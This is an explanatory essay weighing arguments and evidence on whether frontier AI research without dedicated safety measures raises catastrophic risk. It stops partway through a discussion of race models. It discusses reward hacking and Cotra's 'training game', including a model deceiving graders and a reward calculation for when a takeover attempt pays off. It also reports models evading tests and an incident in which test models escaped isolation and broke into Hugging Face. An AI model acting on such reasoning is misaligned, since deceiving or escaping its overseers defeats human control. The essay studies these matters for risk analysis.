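# Does AI research without dedicated safety measures contribute to catastrophic risk?

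## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) research involves designing, training and studying computer systems that do things people normally need intelligence for, such as writing software or interpreting a medical scan. Universities, government institutes and companies all do it, at scales ranging from one student with a laptop to firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system. Some researchers believe that part of this work could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it, if developers build very capable systems and take no special care. Others expect ordinary good engineering to deal with the danger as it comes up.

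Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The term excludes everyday product harms, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, which the product's maker has commercial reasons to fix. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an early survey, sorted the sources of catastrophic risk into malicious use, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI systems. It reserved "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could never recover.

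Dedicated safety measures are the people, tests, controls and decision rules intended to prevent severe harm from a developer's own AI systems. A laboratory can publish excellent papers on AI safety and still lack these measures for the model running in its own data centre.

### Three claims of different strength

Someone who calls AI research dangerous without safeguards may be making any of these claims:

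- All AI research adds to catastrophic risk.
- Research at the frontier adds to catastrophic risk unless developers take special precautions.
- Research at the frontier adds to catastrophic risk even with the safeguards developers use today.

The frontier here is a matter of capability. A frontier developer is an organisation training models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

A single harmless project would disprove the claim that all AI research without dedicated safety measures contributes to catastrophic risk, so defenders of that claim have to argue that small projects contribute indirectly, by supplying methods to big ones. The claim about frontier research without such measures is easier to believe but hard to test, because the best-known frontier companies already do some safety work and nobody can rerun their history without it. The evidence therefore has to come from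 argument, mathematical models, small experiments and accidents.

Some official judgements address the claim about today's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concluded that current techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. I would not rely heavily on either statement.

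In a survey that broad, "insufficient" covers scams as well as mass death. Whether a catastrophic risk is low is a separate question from how low it must be to be acceptable.

Research contributes to risk if it makes the danger greater than it would otherwise have been. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the amount a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. That amount can be negative. A model that finds flaws in software helps intruders, but it also helps the people who repair the software. Anthropic made this argument when it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders access to such a model.

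### How developers train, test and release a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers give it examples rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an immense body of text, images and other data, and a language model learns from it by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. As a safety measure, developers can filter dangerous material, such as details of weapons work, out of the data before the run starts.

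The developer then refines the base model, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score may come from people who rate answers, or from an automatic check on whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, becomes a practical problem at this stage because the score is only a proxy for what they intend. A model that earns points whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Tampering would be an example of reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the designers did not intend. Developers can respond by improving the scoring, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring the training run for cheating.

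Testing overlaps with training and continues up to release. Most tests measure how useful a model is. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could, for example, aid a weapons project or a cyberattack. Many frontier developers tie these evaluations to a safety framework, a published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Outside experts now rate these frameworks.

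Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company judged that the model crossed the lower threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not cross the higher one because it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. A developer can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Both methods depend on tests that work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

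Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, by the same count, and most such efforts remain voluntary. They are largely self-governance, in which companies set, apply and revise their own rules, alone or through an industry body.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It often begins some time before the public hears of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Safety measures during internal deployment include limiting which company systems the model can reach and keeping logs that someone reads. Outsiders can check little of this. Public scrutiny pushes companies to fix problems in released products, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in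 AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent pressure on internal use.

Developers also decide how to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. With hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses these abilities once copies of an open-weight model are in circulation, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Anthropic hosts the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted users.

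### Three routes from research to catastrophe

The most direct route from AI research to catastrophe is an accident inside the laboratory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited, so the incident illustrates the route but was not itself a catastrophe. It shows that a model can do damage outside the company that developed it even if the company has not released it.

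Catastrophe could also follow from the release or theft of a dangerous model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft among the harms possible before any public launch. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities "to cause serious damage". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes its remedy, which was to pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. This happens on the company's servers, so a thief who copied the weights would get the abilities without the safeguard. The same would be true for everyone else if a company published the weights of a comparable model.

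The slowest route is publication of methods that others use. Most of today's leading models rest on the transformer, a network design that early on brought large gains in machine translation. Its inventors' work can end up in a dangerous system even if they never build one themselves. Publication also spreads methods such as distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, since it needs a teacher, but it quickly spreads abilities to groups that could not have afforded to develop them. This route is hard to use as evidence because thousands of papers contribute to any frontier model, which makes it hard to say how much each one adds to the risk, and because safety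 methods spread through publication too.

A university group that trains small models to recognise plant diseases could contribute to catastrophic risk only through what it publishes, and its share of any eventual harm would be minute. Its models cannot escape human control, and nobody would gain much by stealing them. The risk is greater at a company that trains agents, AI systems that pursue goals and use tools with little human oversight, to find flaws in software. An accident, a theft or a careless release could each do serious harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described the work.

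The two cases usually differ in money and chips, though less clearly than they used to. For example, a university group that downloads a strong open-weight model and trains it further starts with abilities that someone else paid to develop.

Frontier AI capabilities also advance quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, lists problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Many scenarios in which humans lose control of AI assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches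 people across the full range of cognitive work, but the weapons and cyberattack scenarios do not require it.

### What "by default" means

Much of the dispute depends on what "by default" means. The phrase can mean what happens if developers take no specific countermeasures, or what happens if things carry on as they are. The two meanings differ once developers start taking countermeasures.

The conditional sense is the older one in this debate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "Is the default outcome doom?", and argues that AI far beyond human ability would probably be harmful "without careful countermeasures". The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines the condition more exactly in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions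 hold: companies race to train the most powerful models they can, a training method built on human feedback scales up far enough, and companies make only a "naive safety effort". In a naive effort, as Cotra describes it, a company works hard to make its model behave well from day to day but takes only the basic and obvious steps against a takeover. She says she adopts the racing and naive-effort assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them.

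John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* uses "default" in the other sense, to mean the current trajectory of more data, more computing power and researchers trying whatever seems to work. Wentworth gave that path about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga also starts from current practice but concludes that today's tools "will probably suffice", while adding that developers should still do "all the obvious things for alignment".

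Part of this disagreement is real, and part is about what counts as a safety measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to score a model's outputs during training, is an alignment technique, but it also makes a chatbot pleasant enough to sell. Well-behaved models are evidence that the default is fairly safe if this training is part of the default, or that countermeasures work if it counts as a countermeasure. Most of agarriga's evidence comes from models that had already had this kind of training, so it bears more on whether today's safeguards suffice than on what would happen without any.

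The conditional sense is the more useful one for judging safety measures, with ordinary product work left inside the baseline. By default, then, means what happens if developers take no specific countermeasures against severe harm. It is a conditional claim and not a forecast, and a little probability makes the difference plain. Let C be a catastrophe, N a world in which frontier developers take no dedicated measures, and M a world in which they do. Then

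P(C) = P(C | N) × P(N) + P(C | M) × P(M).

The claim about frontier research without precautions concerns P(C | N), the chance of catastrophe given no dedicated measures. The claim about today's safeguards concerns P(C | M), where M is the measures companies actually use. If, hypothetically, P(C | N) were 60% but the chance of N only 10%, the case with no dedicated measures would add six percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe. Someone can therefore accept that catastrophe is the default outcome without such measures and still think it unlikely, because they expect developers to adopt them. They may worry less than someone who thinks the default is fairly mild but expects no developer to act.

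## Arguments that AI research is catastrophic by default, and the replies

Some people believe that P(C | N) is high, meaning that catastrophe is likely if developers take no dedicated safety measures. Early defenders of this belief reasoned about machines that nobody knew how to build. More recent defenders start from how companies train models, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

### The 2010 dispute over the "Scary Idea"

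Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He was looking for a way to build "Friendly AI", an AGI whose goals would stay good for humans however intelligent it became. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were telling people working on AGI to stop. Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, complained about blog comments saying that creating an AGI without proving it friendly was equivalent to killing everyone. He explained why he disagreed in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

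Goertzel had inside knowledge of the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and where he held the title of director of research for a time. He also had a project to defend, because accepting the position he was criticising would have meant giving up practical work on AGI.

Goertzel named that position the "Scary Idea". In his wording, it holds that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous" AGI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he disputed "highly likely" and the demand for proof, which no amount of careful testing could satisfy.

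He had found no clear statement of the argument anywhere, so he pieced one together from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning a burst of self-improvement too fast for people to stop.
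- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for humans unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted all the premises. He found only the one about random minds reasonably plausible, and he doubted even that, since great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other beings. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. That reply is weaker than it looks, because those changes happened inside human brains. This leaves open whether a rough copy of human values in a machine would change in ways people could live with.

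Much of the dispute turned on rapid self-improvement. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, quotes the reasoning from an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 and has since partly repudiated. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

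2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

so computing speed would grow without limit in four years. Yudkowsky's figures gave 2021 as the year when computers would match the processing power of the brain. The sum works only if thinking is the sole bottleneck, and faster thinkers would still have to wait for factories to make chips and for experiments to finish.

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but thought it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to notice. He had no strong sense of the odds that a takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven design would end well.

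Goertzel also rejected the remedy of proving an AGI safe before building it. He argued that a proof about a program applies to the physical world only under assumptions about physics, which scientists revise, and that nobody knows how to define "safety" precisely enough to prove anything about it. His own design for a nearly provable AGI would have needed far too much computing power to build. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their ethics along with their abilities, form a theory from the results, and only then decide whether to go ahead or pause. This plan includes dedicated safety research, so the disagreement was partly about whether experiment or proof should come first. Goertzel also thought waiting would do harm, since he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases, and he worried more about malicious people using early systems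 than about a takeoff.

Goertzel's 2010 essay lists Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. By 2015 Goertzel was describing Bostrom's position as very close to it. In his summary, Bostrom held that superintelligence would very probably lead to something like human extermination unless its makers met some very particular conditions. Goertzel's main complaint was still that people discussed formal arguments as if they showed that terrible outcomes were likely, when they showed only that such outcomes were possible. He added that the danger lay in building AI to maximise a reward, which is only one way of building it.

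### Cotra's route from training to takeover

Cotra's 2022 argument answers both complaints. She considers a single training method that companies already used, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, and concludes that a takeover is likely under stated conditions. In her example, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model named Alex to do scientific research.

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in a wide range of data, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex works through mathematics puzzles, games, programming jobs and business questions, and receives rewards from human raters and automatic checks. The algorithm adjusts Alex to maximise the total reward over each episode, which is one run through a task. Developers had already used all these techniques by 2022, and only the scale, variety and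 difficulty of the tasks are new.

Cotra's scaling assumption is that this recipe, with larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces systems that can advance science on their own and could together defeat humanity if they tried. She did not defend this assumption, which is empirical. Events since 2022 have favoured it, at least on science. Anthropic's newest model has solved open problems in physics. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

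The racing assumption is a prediction about human conduct, namely that companies will not pause before their models can overpower everyone. The same employees described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Under the naive-safety assumption, Magma works hard on what Cotra calls behavioural safety. It gives Alex low rewards for lying or causing harm, looks for situations in which Alex misbehaves, trains the misbehaviour away and tests again. Frontier developers now do more than this, so her argument describes them less accurately than it once did.

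She first infers from these premises that Alex would come to understand its own situation. A model able to do machine-learning research must know how developers train models, and its training data would be full of evidence about what human raters notice and like. Researchers can test for this understanding, and models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which fits her prediction.

Cotra argues that such a model would learn to please its graders, because graders make mistakes. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Modern graders also have biases and make mistakes, which a model can exploit by flattering them, polishing the parts of its work that they check, or causing harms that they tend to overlook. She calls this strategy "playing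 the training game".

Better supervision does not remove the problem. Suppose honest work and game-playing usually earn the same reward, but in a fraction e of cases the graders are wrong and going along with their error earns d extra points. Game-playing then earns e × d more points per case on average. If graders err in 2% of cases and the bonus is 10 points, the advantage is 0.2 points. More thoughtful graders make e smaller, but it reaches zero only if the model never encounters an error it can exploit, and even then honest work only earns the same reward as game-playing.

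Graders do make systematic errors, but it is a matter of judgement whether training would find the game-playing strategy and favour it over an honest one that scores almost as well. Cotra says she has not found the arguments compelling that training would settle on honesty because it is simpler. Experiments on reward-seeking in present models now provide direct evidence on the question.

In the laboratory, game-playing does limited damage, as when employees flatter a manager. It becomes dangerous when Magma sets hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. The copies design better chips and training methods, which allow more and better copies. Magma's staff lose track of the details and rely on crude signals, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

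At some point, she argues, seizing control would earn more than continuing to please people. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, T the reward after a success, F the reward after a failure and H the reward for carrying on under human control. An attempt has the higher expected reward when

pT + (1 − p)F > H, or p > (H − F) / (T − F).

With invented values of T = 100, H = 90 and F = 0, the attempt is worthwhile for the model once its chance of success exceeds 90%. If Magma punishes failed attempts so heavily that F falls to −900, the threshold rises to 99%. This is why Cotra expects that punishing early warning signs would lead a model to wait for a better chance of success instead of making it safe.

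The calculation depends on Alex still pursuing reward in this way outside training, even though nothing after the end of an episode counted during training. Cotra thinks this assumption may well be false, but that it would not matter much if it were. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Alex's goals might be just as indirectly related to what it was trained for, but almost any goal is easier to pursue with freedom and resources than under the control of people who can retrain the system. Alex might also end up wanting to help humans, but she argues that training would not favour this goal over the others, since a model with any of them would behave the same way while it was being graded.

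The takeover step depends on judgement more than any other, and nobody can test it safely, because that would mean giving a model a real chance to overpower civilisation. Milder evidence is ambiguous, since a model may be safe after researchers train out every bad behaviour they find, or it may have learned to recognise their tests. Cotra points this out herself and writes that she is not confident even of her conditional claim. She chose the fast, single-model scenario because it was easy to explain, but she expected slower progress and more specialised models.

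### Would training really produce the wrong goals?

Cotra sees no reason to expect training to favour a wish to help people, but John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* suggests one. To predict human writing and behaviour well, a model needs some concept of what people value. Wentworth hypothesises that human values may be a "natural abstraction", a pattern that many different learners would pick up because it summarises the world efficiently. Later training would then only have to make the model act on a concept it already had, and fairly rough feedback might be enough. This also somewhat weakens the premise about fragile values, since no programmer would have to write the values down.

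However, the same model would also have a concept of what its raters will approve. The two concepts agree almost everywhere, but where they differ, the feedback fits the raters' approval better, which is the training game problem again. Wentworth recognized that imperfect feedback could mislead a model in this way, and he estimated a 10% chance that alignment by default would work, which is little reason to rely on it.

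Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks the premise about random minds. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. If counting functions were a good way to predict the results of training, neural networks should almost always fail on new data, but they usually do well. The number of possible unfriendly minds is therefore little evidence of how often training produces one. This seems to me a decisive objection to the oldest form of the argument. It is less effective against Cotra, whose main argument depends on which behaviour earns more reward.

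Their earlier essay, *AI is easy to control* (2023), bears more directly on Cotra's case. Belrose and Pope argue that parents and employers can influence a person only from the outside, whereas a developer can read and alter every parameter of a model, test it in thousands of staged situations, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. They also argue that training works against hidden schemes, because the parts of a network used for a secret plot don't help with the task, and the algorithm will tend to repurpose them to improve the score. And because moral judgements are common throughout the training data, they expect models to learn ordinary values early, before they are capable of sophisticated deception. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

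Much of this is persuasive for a model whose plot would reduce its reward. Cotra's model, however, earns extra reward by understanding its graders, so a training algorithm that follows the score would strengthen that understanding. Access to every parameter is also less useful than it sounds while nobody can say what most of them do. The point about timing is stronger. If a model develops decent values before it can deceive, Cotra's game-playing strategy has to displace them, and she has no direct evidence on how hard that would be.

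### Would a misaligned model get its chance?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products by organisations. Factories took decades to adopt electricity because they had to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields where mistakes can kill people and regulators want evidence first. If they are right, Magma could not suddenly deploy a vast automated workforce.

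They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can affect the world only through the access people give it, which they can restrict with familiar measures such as minimal permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs. They argue that a machine that took its instructions dangerously literally would show this fault in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

The fault in Cotra's model would not show in small jobs, because the model earns reward by behaving well in them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to address through testing and monitoring. They may be right, but testing for deception is a dedicated safety measure. To that extent, they are arguing that countermeasures will work, which is compatible with Cotra's claim about what happens without them.

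Their case also depends on where the danger arises. A hospital or a bank may take ten years to hand serious decisions to AI, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade customers or regulators. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face likewise began inside a developer's own tests. The slow spread of AI through the economy is a good reason to doubt that all of society would lose control at once, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory that is automating its own work.

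### Does high-reliability engineering carry over?

People who build aircraft and bridges already have methods for dealing with rare and terrible failures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has criticised people worried about existential risk for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering professions. He thinks such practices can make AI safe and has suggested a written specification of perhaps 300 pages describing how a system should behave.

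Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew in his reply on his work as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do in every situation that mattered. For example, a sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, within stated limits for noise and drift. The engineers also understood why each device should work, and they compared test results quantitatively with that understanding so that any mismatch would reveal something they had missed.

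Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs companies on its own. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for running a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AGI would be valuable because it could handle what its designers had not foreseen. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI would obey even a specification that lists only what it must never do, such as break the law.

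His other argument is that developers have no theory for predicting from tests how an AGI would behave once it had a real opportunity to take power. The probe's sensor also had to work the first time it met the Sun's atmosphere, but its designers could use physics to predict from their test chambers how it would perform there. He thinks growing the system gradually does not solve this. If engineers feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little about the full-sized bomb by setting off one a tenth as strong, then one twice as strong as that.

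In the discussion that followed, one commenter defended the more modest goal of making a single model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, while accepting that this solves only part of the problem. Byrnes answered that a car can be extremely reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. He was willing to believe that developers could make language models equally reliable at a particular thing in a particular situation. But he noted that, despite years of work, users could still "jailbreak" every model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

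Achiam and Byrnes disagree less than their tone suggests. Byrnes considers high-reliability engineering practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, and he complains that no AI company knows how to apply them to AGI or seems inclined to try. Achiam's approach has a lot to offer for today's agents, because developers can list the agents' permissions and test their tasks. Byrnes doubts that the AGI he fears will be a language model. His argument applies once a system acts freely in circumstances that nobody could test in advance. Ordinary engineering could therefore work well until such a system exists, and then be insufficient.

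### The claim that today's safety work would fail as well

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), take the argument furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. While Cotra's claim is about P(C | N), they argue that P(C | M) is almost as high, because the measures companies use would make hardly any difference.

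Some who argue that AI research is catastrophic by default start from the fact that developers grow models through training instead of designing them part by part. Training selects for behaviour, and the preferences behind that behaviour can be ones nobody would have predicted. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. If a superintelligence's preferences were connected this loosely to its training, the argument goes, it would have no use for people.

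Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity gets only one attempt, because safety methods must work on the first system able to defeat everyone, and all experience with those methods will come from weaker systems. Space probes and nuclear reactors have failed even when engineers understood the principles well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare current alignment research to alchemy and call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

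Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about the single attempt is close to Byrnes's, and it is a serious objection to treating good results on today's models as proof about later ones. Their near-certainty is harder to support because it requires every hopeful possibility to fail, including Wentworth's natural abstractions, early-learned values of the kind Belrose and Pope describe, and help from weaker AI systems in supervising stronger ones. If three such routes each had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the routes are not independent, since they would all fail for the same lack of understanding. That might justify great pessimism, but it is still a judgement about a field that changes every year. Cotra wrote that avoiding takeover probably takes specific measures, but that she was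 not claiming it is inherently very hard.

### What AI researchers estimate

A month after that book appeared, Karanam wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "our survey suggests not". The survey, by a team at University College London, covered more than 4,000 researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both results can be true, because a researcher may rank extinction low among everyday worries and still think the present pace unwise. Neither result measures the probability of catastrophe.

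The standard source for probabilities is still an October 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Kauk (2026) used it as the human benchmark in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for the London survey. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but was still preparing the results when it published the *FAQ*.

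One version of the main question asked how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority of high ones raised the mean. Other randomly assigned versions had medians of 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

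The response rate was 15%, so worried researchers may have answered more often than others. But the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure, but it includes many first guesses. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and argued that such framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat.

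A more basic limitation for the dispute over defaults is that the survey question was about AI advances in general and did not specify whether developers would take precautions. One researcher might put the risk of catastrophe at 50% without dedicated safety measures and 1% with them, and the chance that there are no such measures at 8%, which gives an overall risk of 4.9%. Another might put the risk at 5% with or without safety measures. Both would answer "5%", although they disagree about whether safety work matters.

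The organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a question closer to the conditional claim, adapting the 2023 wording and adding a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns against comparing this directly with the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to attend, the answer format was different, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. No published survey has yet put a question with that condition to a large sample of AI researchers.

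## Mathematical models of competition between careful and careless developers

Cotra assumed that companies would race to build the most powerful models they could. Game theorists have tried to show how developers' interests would lead them to race, and how careful they would still be while racing. In their models, a disaster can become likely even though every developer would prefer a safe result.

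### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety.
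- s is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
- Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up.

Each team scores c − s, so any increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

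Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. The rival would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under s − Δ, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise safety only to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

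With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5, the rival could win with safety just under 0.3, a better expected payoff than the 0.25 from losing. At enmity 1, a loser gets nothing even when the leader succeeds, so safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for total safety.

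The more capable team wins in all these cases, but a careless rival still increases the risk because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead of it.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
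| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge about capabilities makes the two-team race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but those risks matter only if it wins, which requires the other team to be weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

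The ranking of private and public knowledge can reverse, making private knowledge more dangerous. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. It is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

Adding teams increases the risk in most versions of the model, but can reduce it when knowledge is private and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10 and enmity 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

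Later work suggests that information about rivals' capabilities is less dangerous than earlier work implied. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a competitor who overestimates its rival may rush unnecessarily, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. These results don't support a general rule that developers should either publish or hide how capable their systems are.

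### When it is rational to be careful

Teams in the race model cannot make agreements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, asked when a company would choose to be careful in the expectation that others would be too. Let p be the chance that the other company is careful. Let a be the payoff when both are careful, b the payoff from being careful alone, c the payoff from being careless alone (no longer capability), and d the payoff when both are careless. Being careful is rational when

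pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

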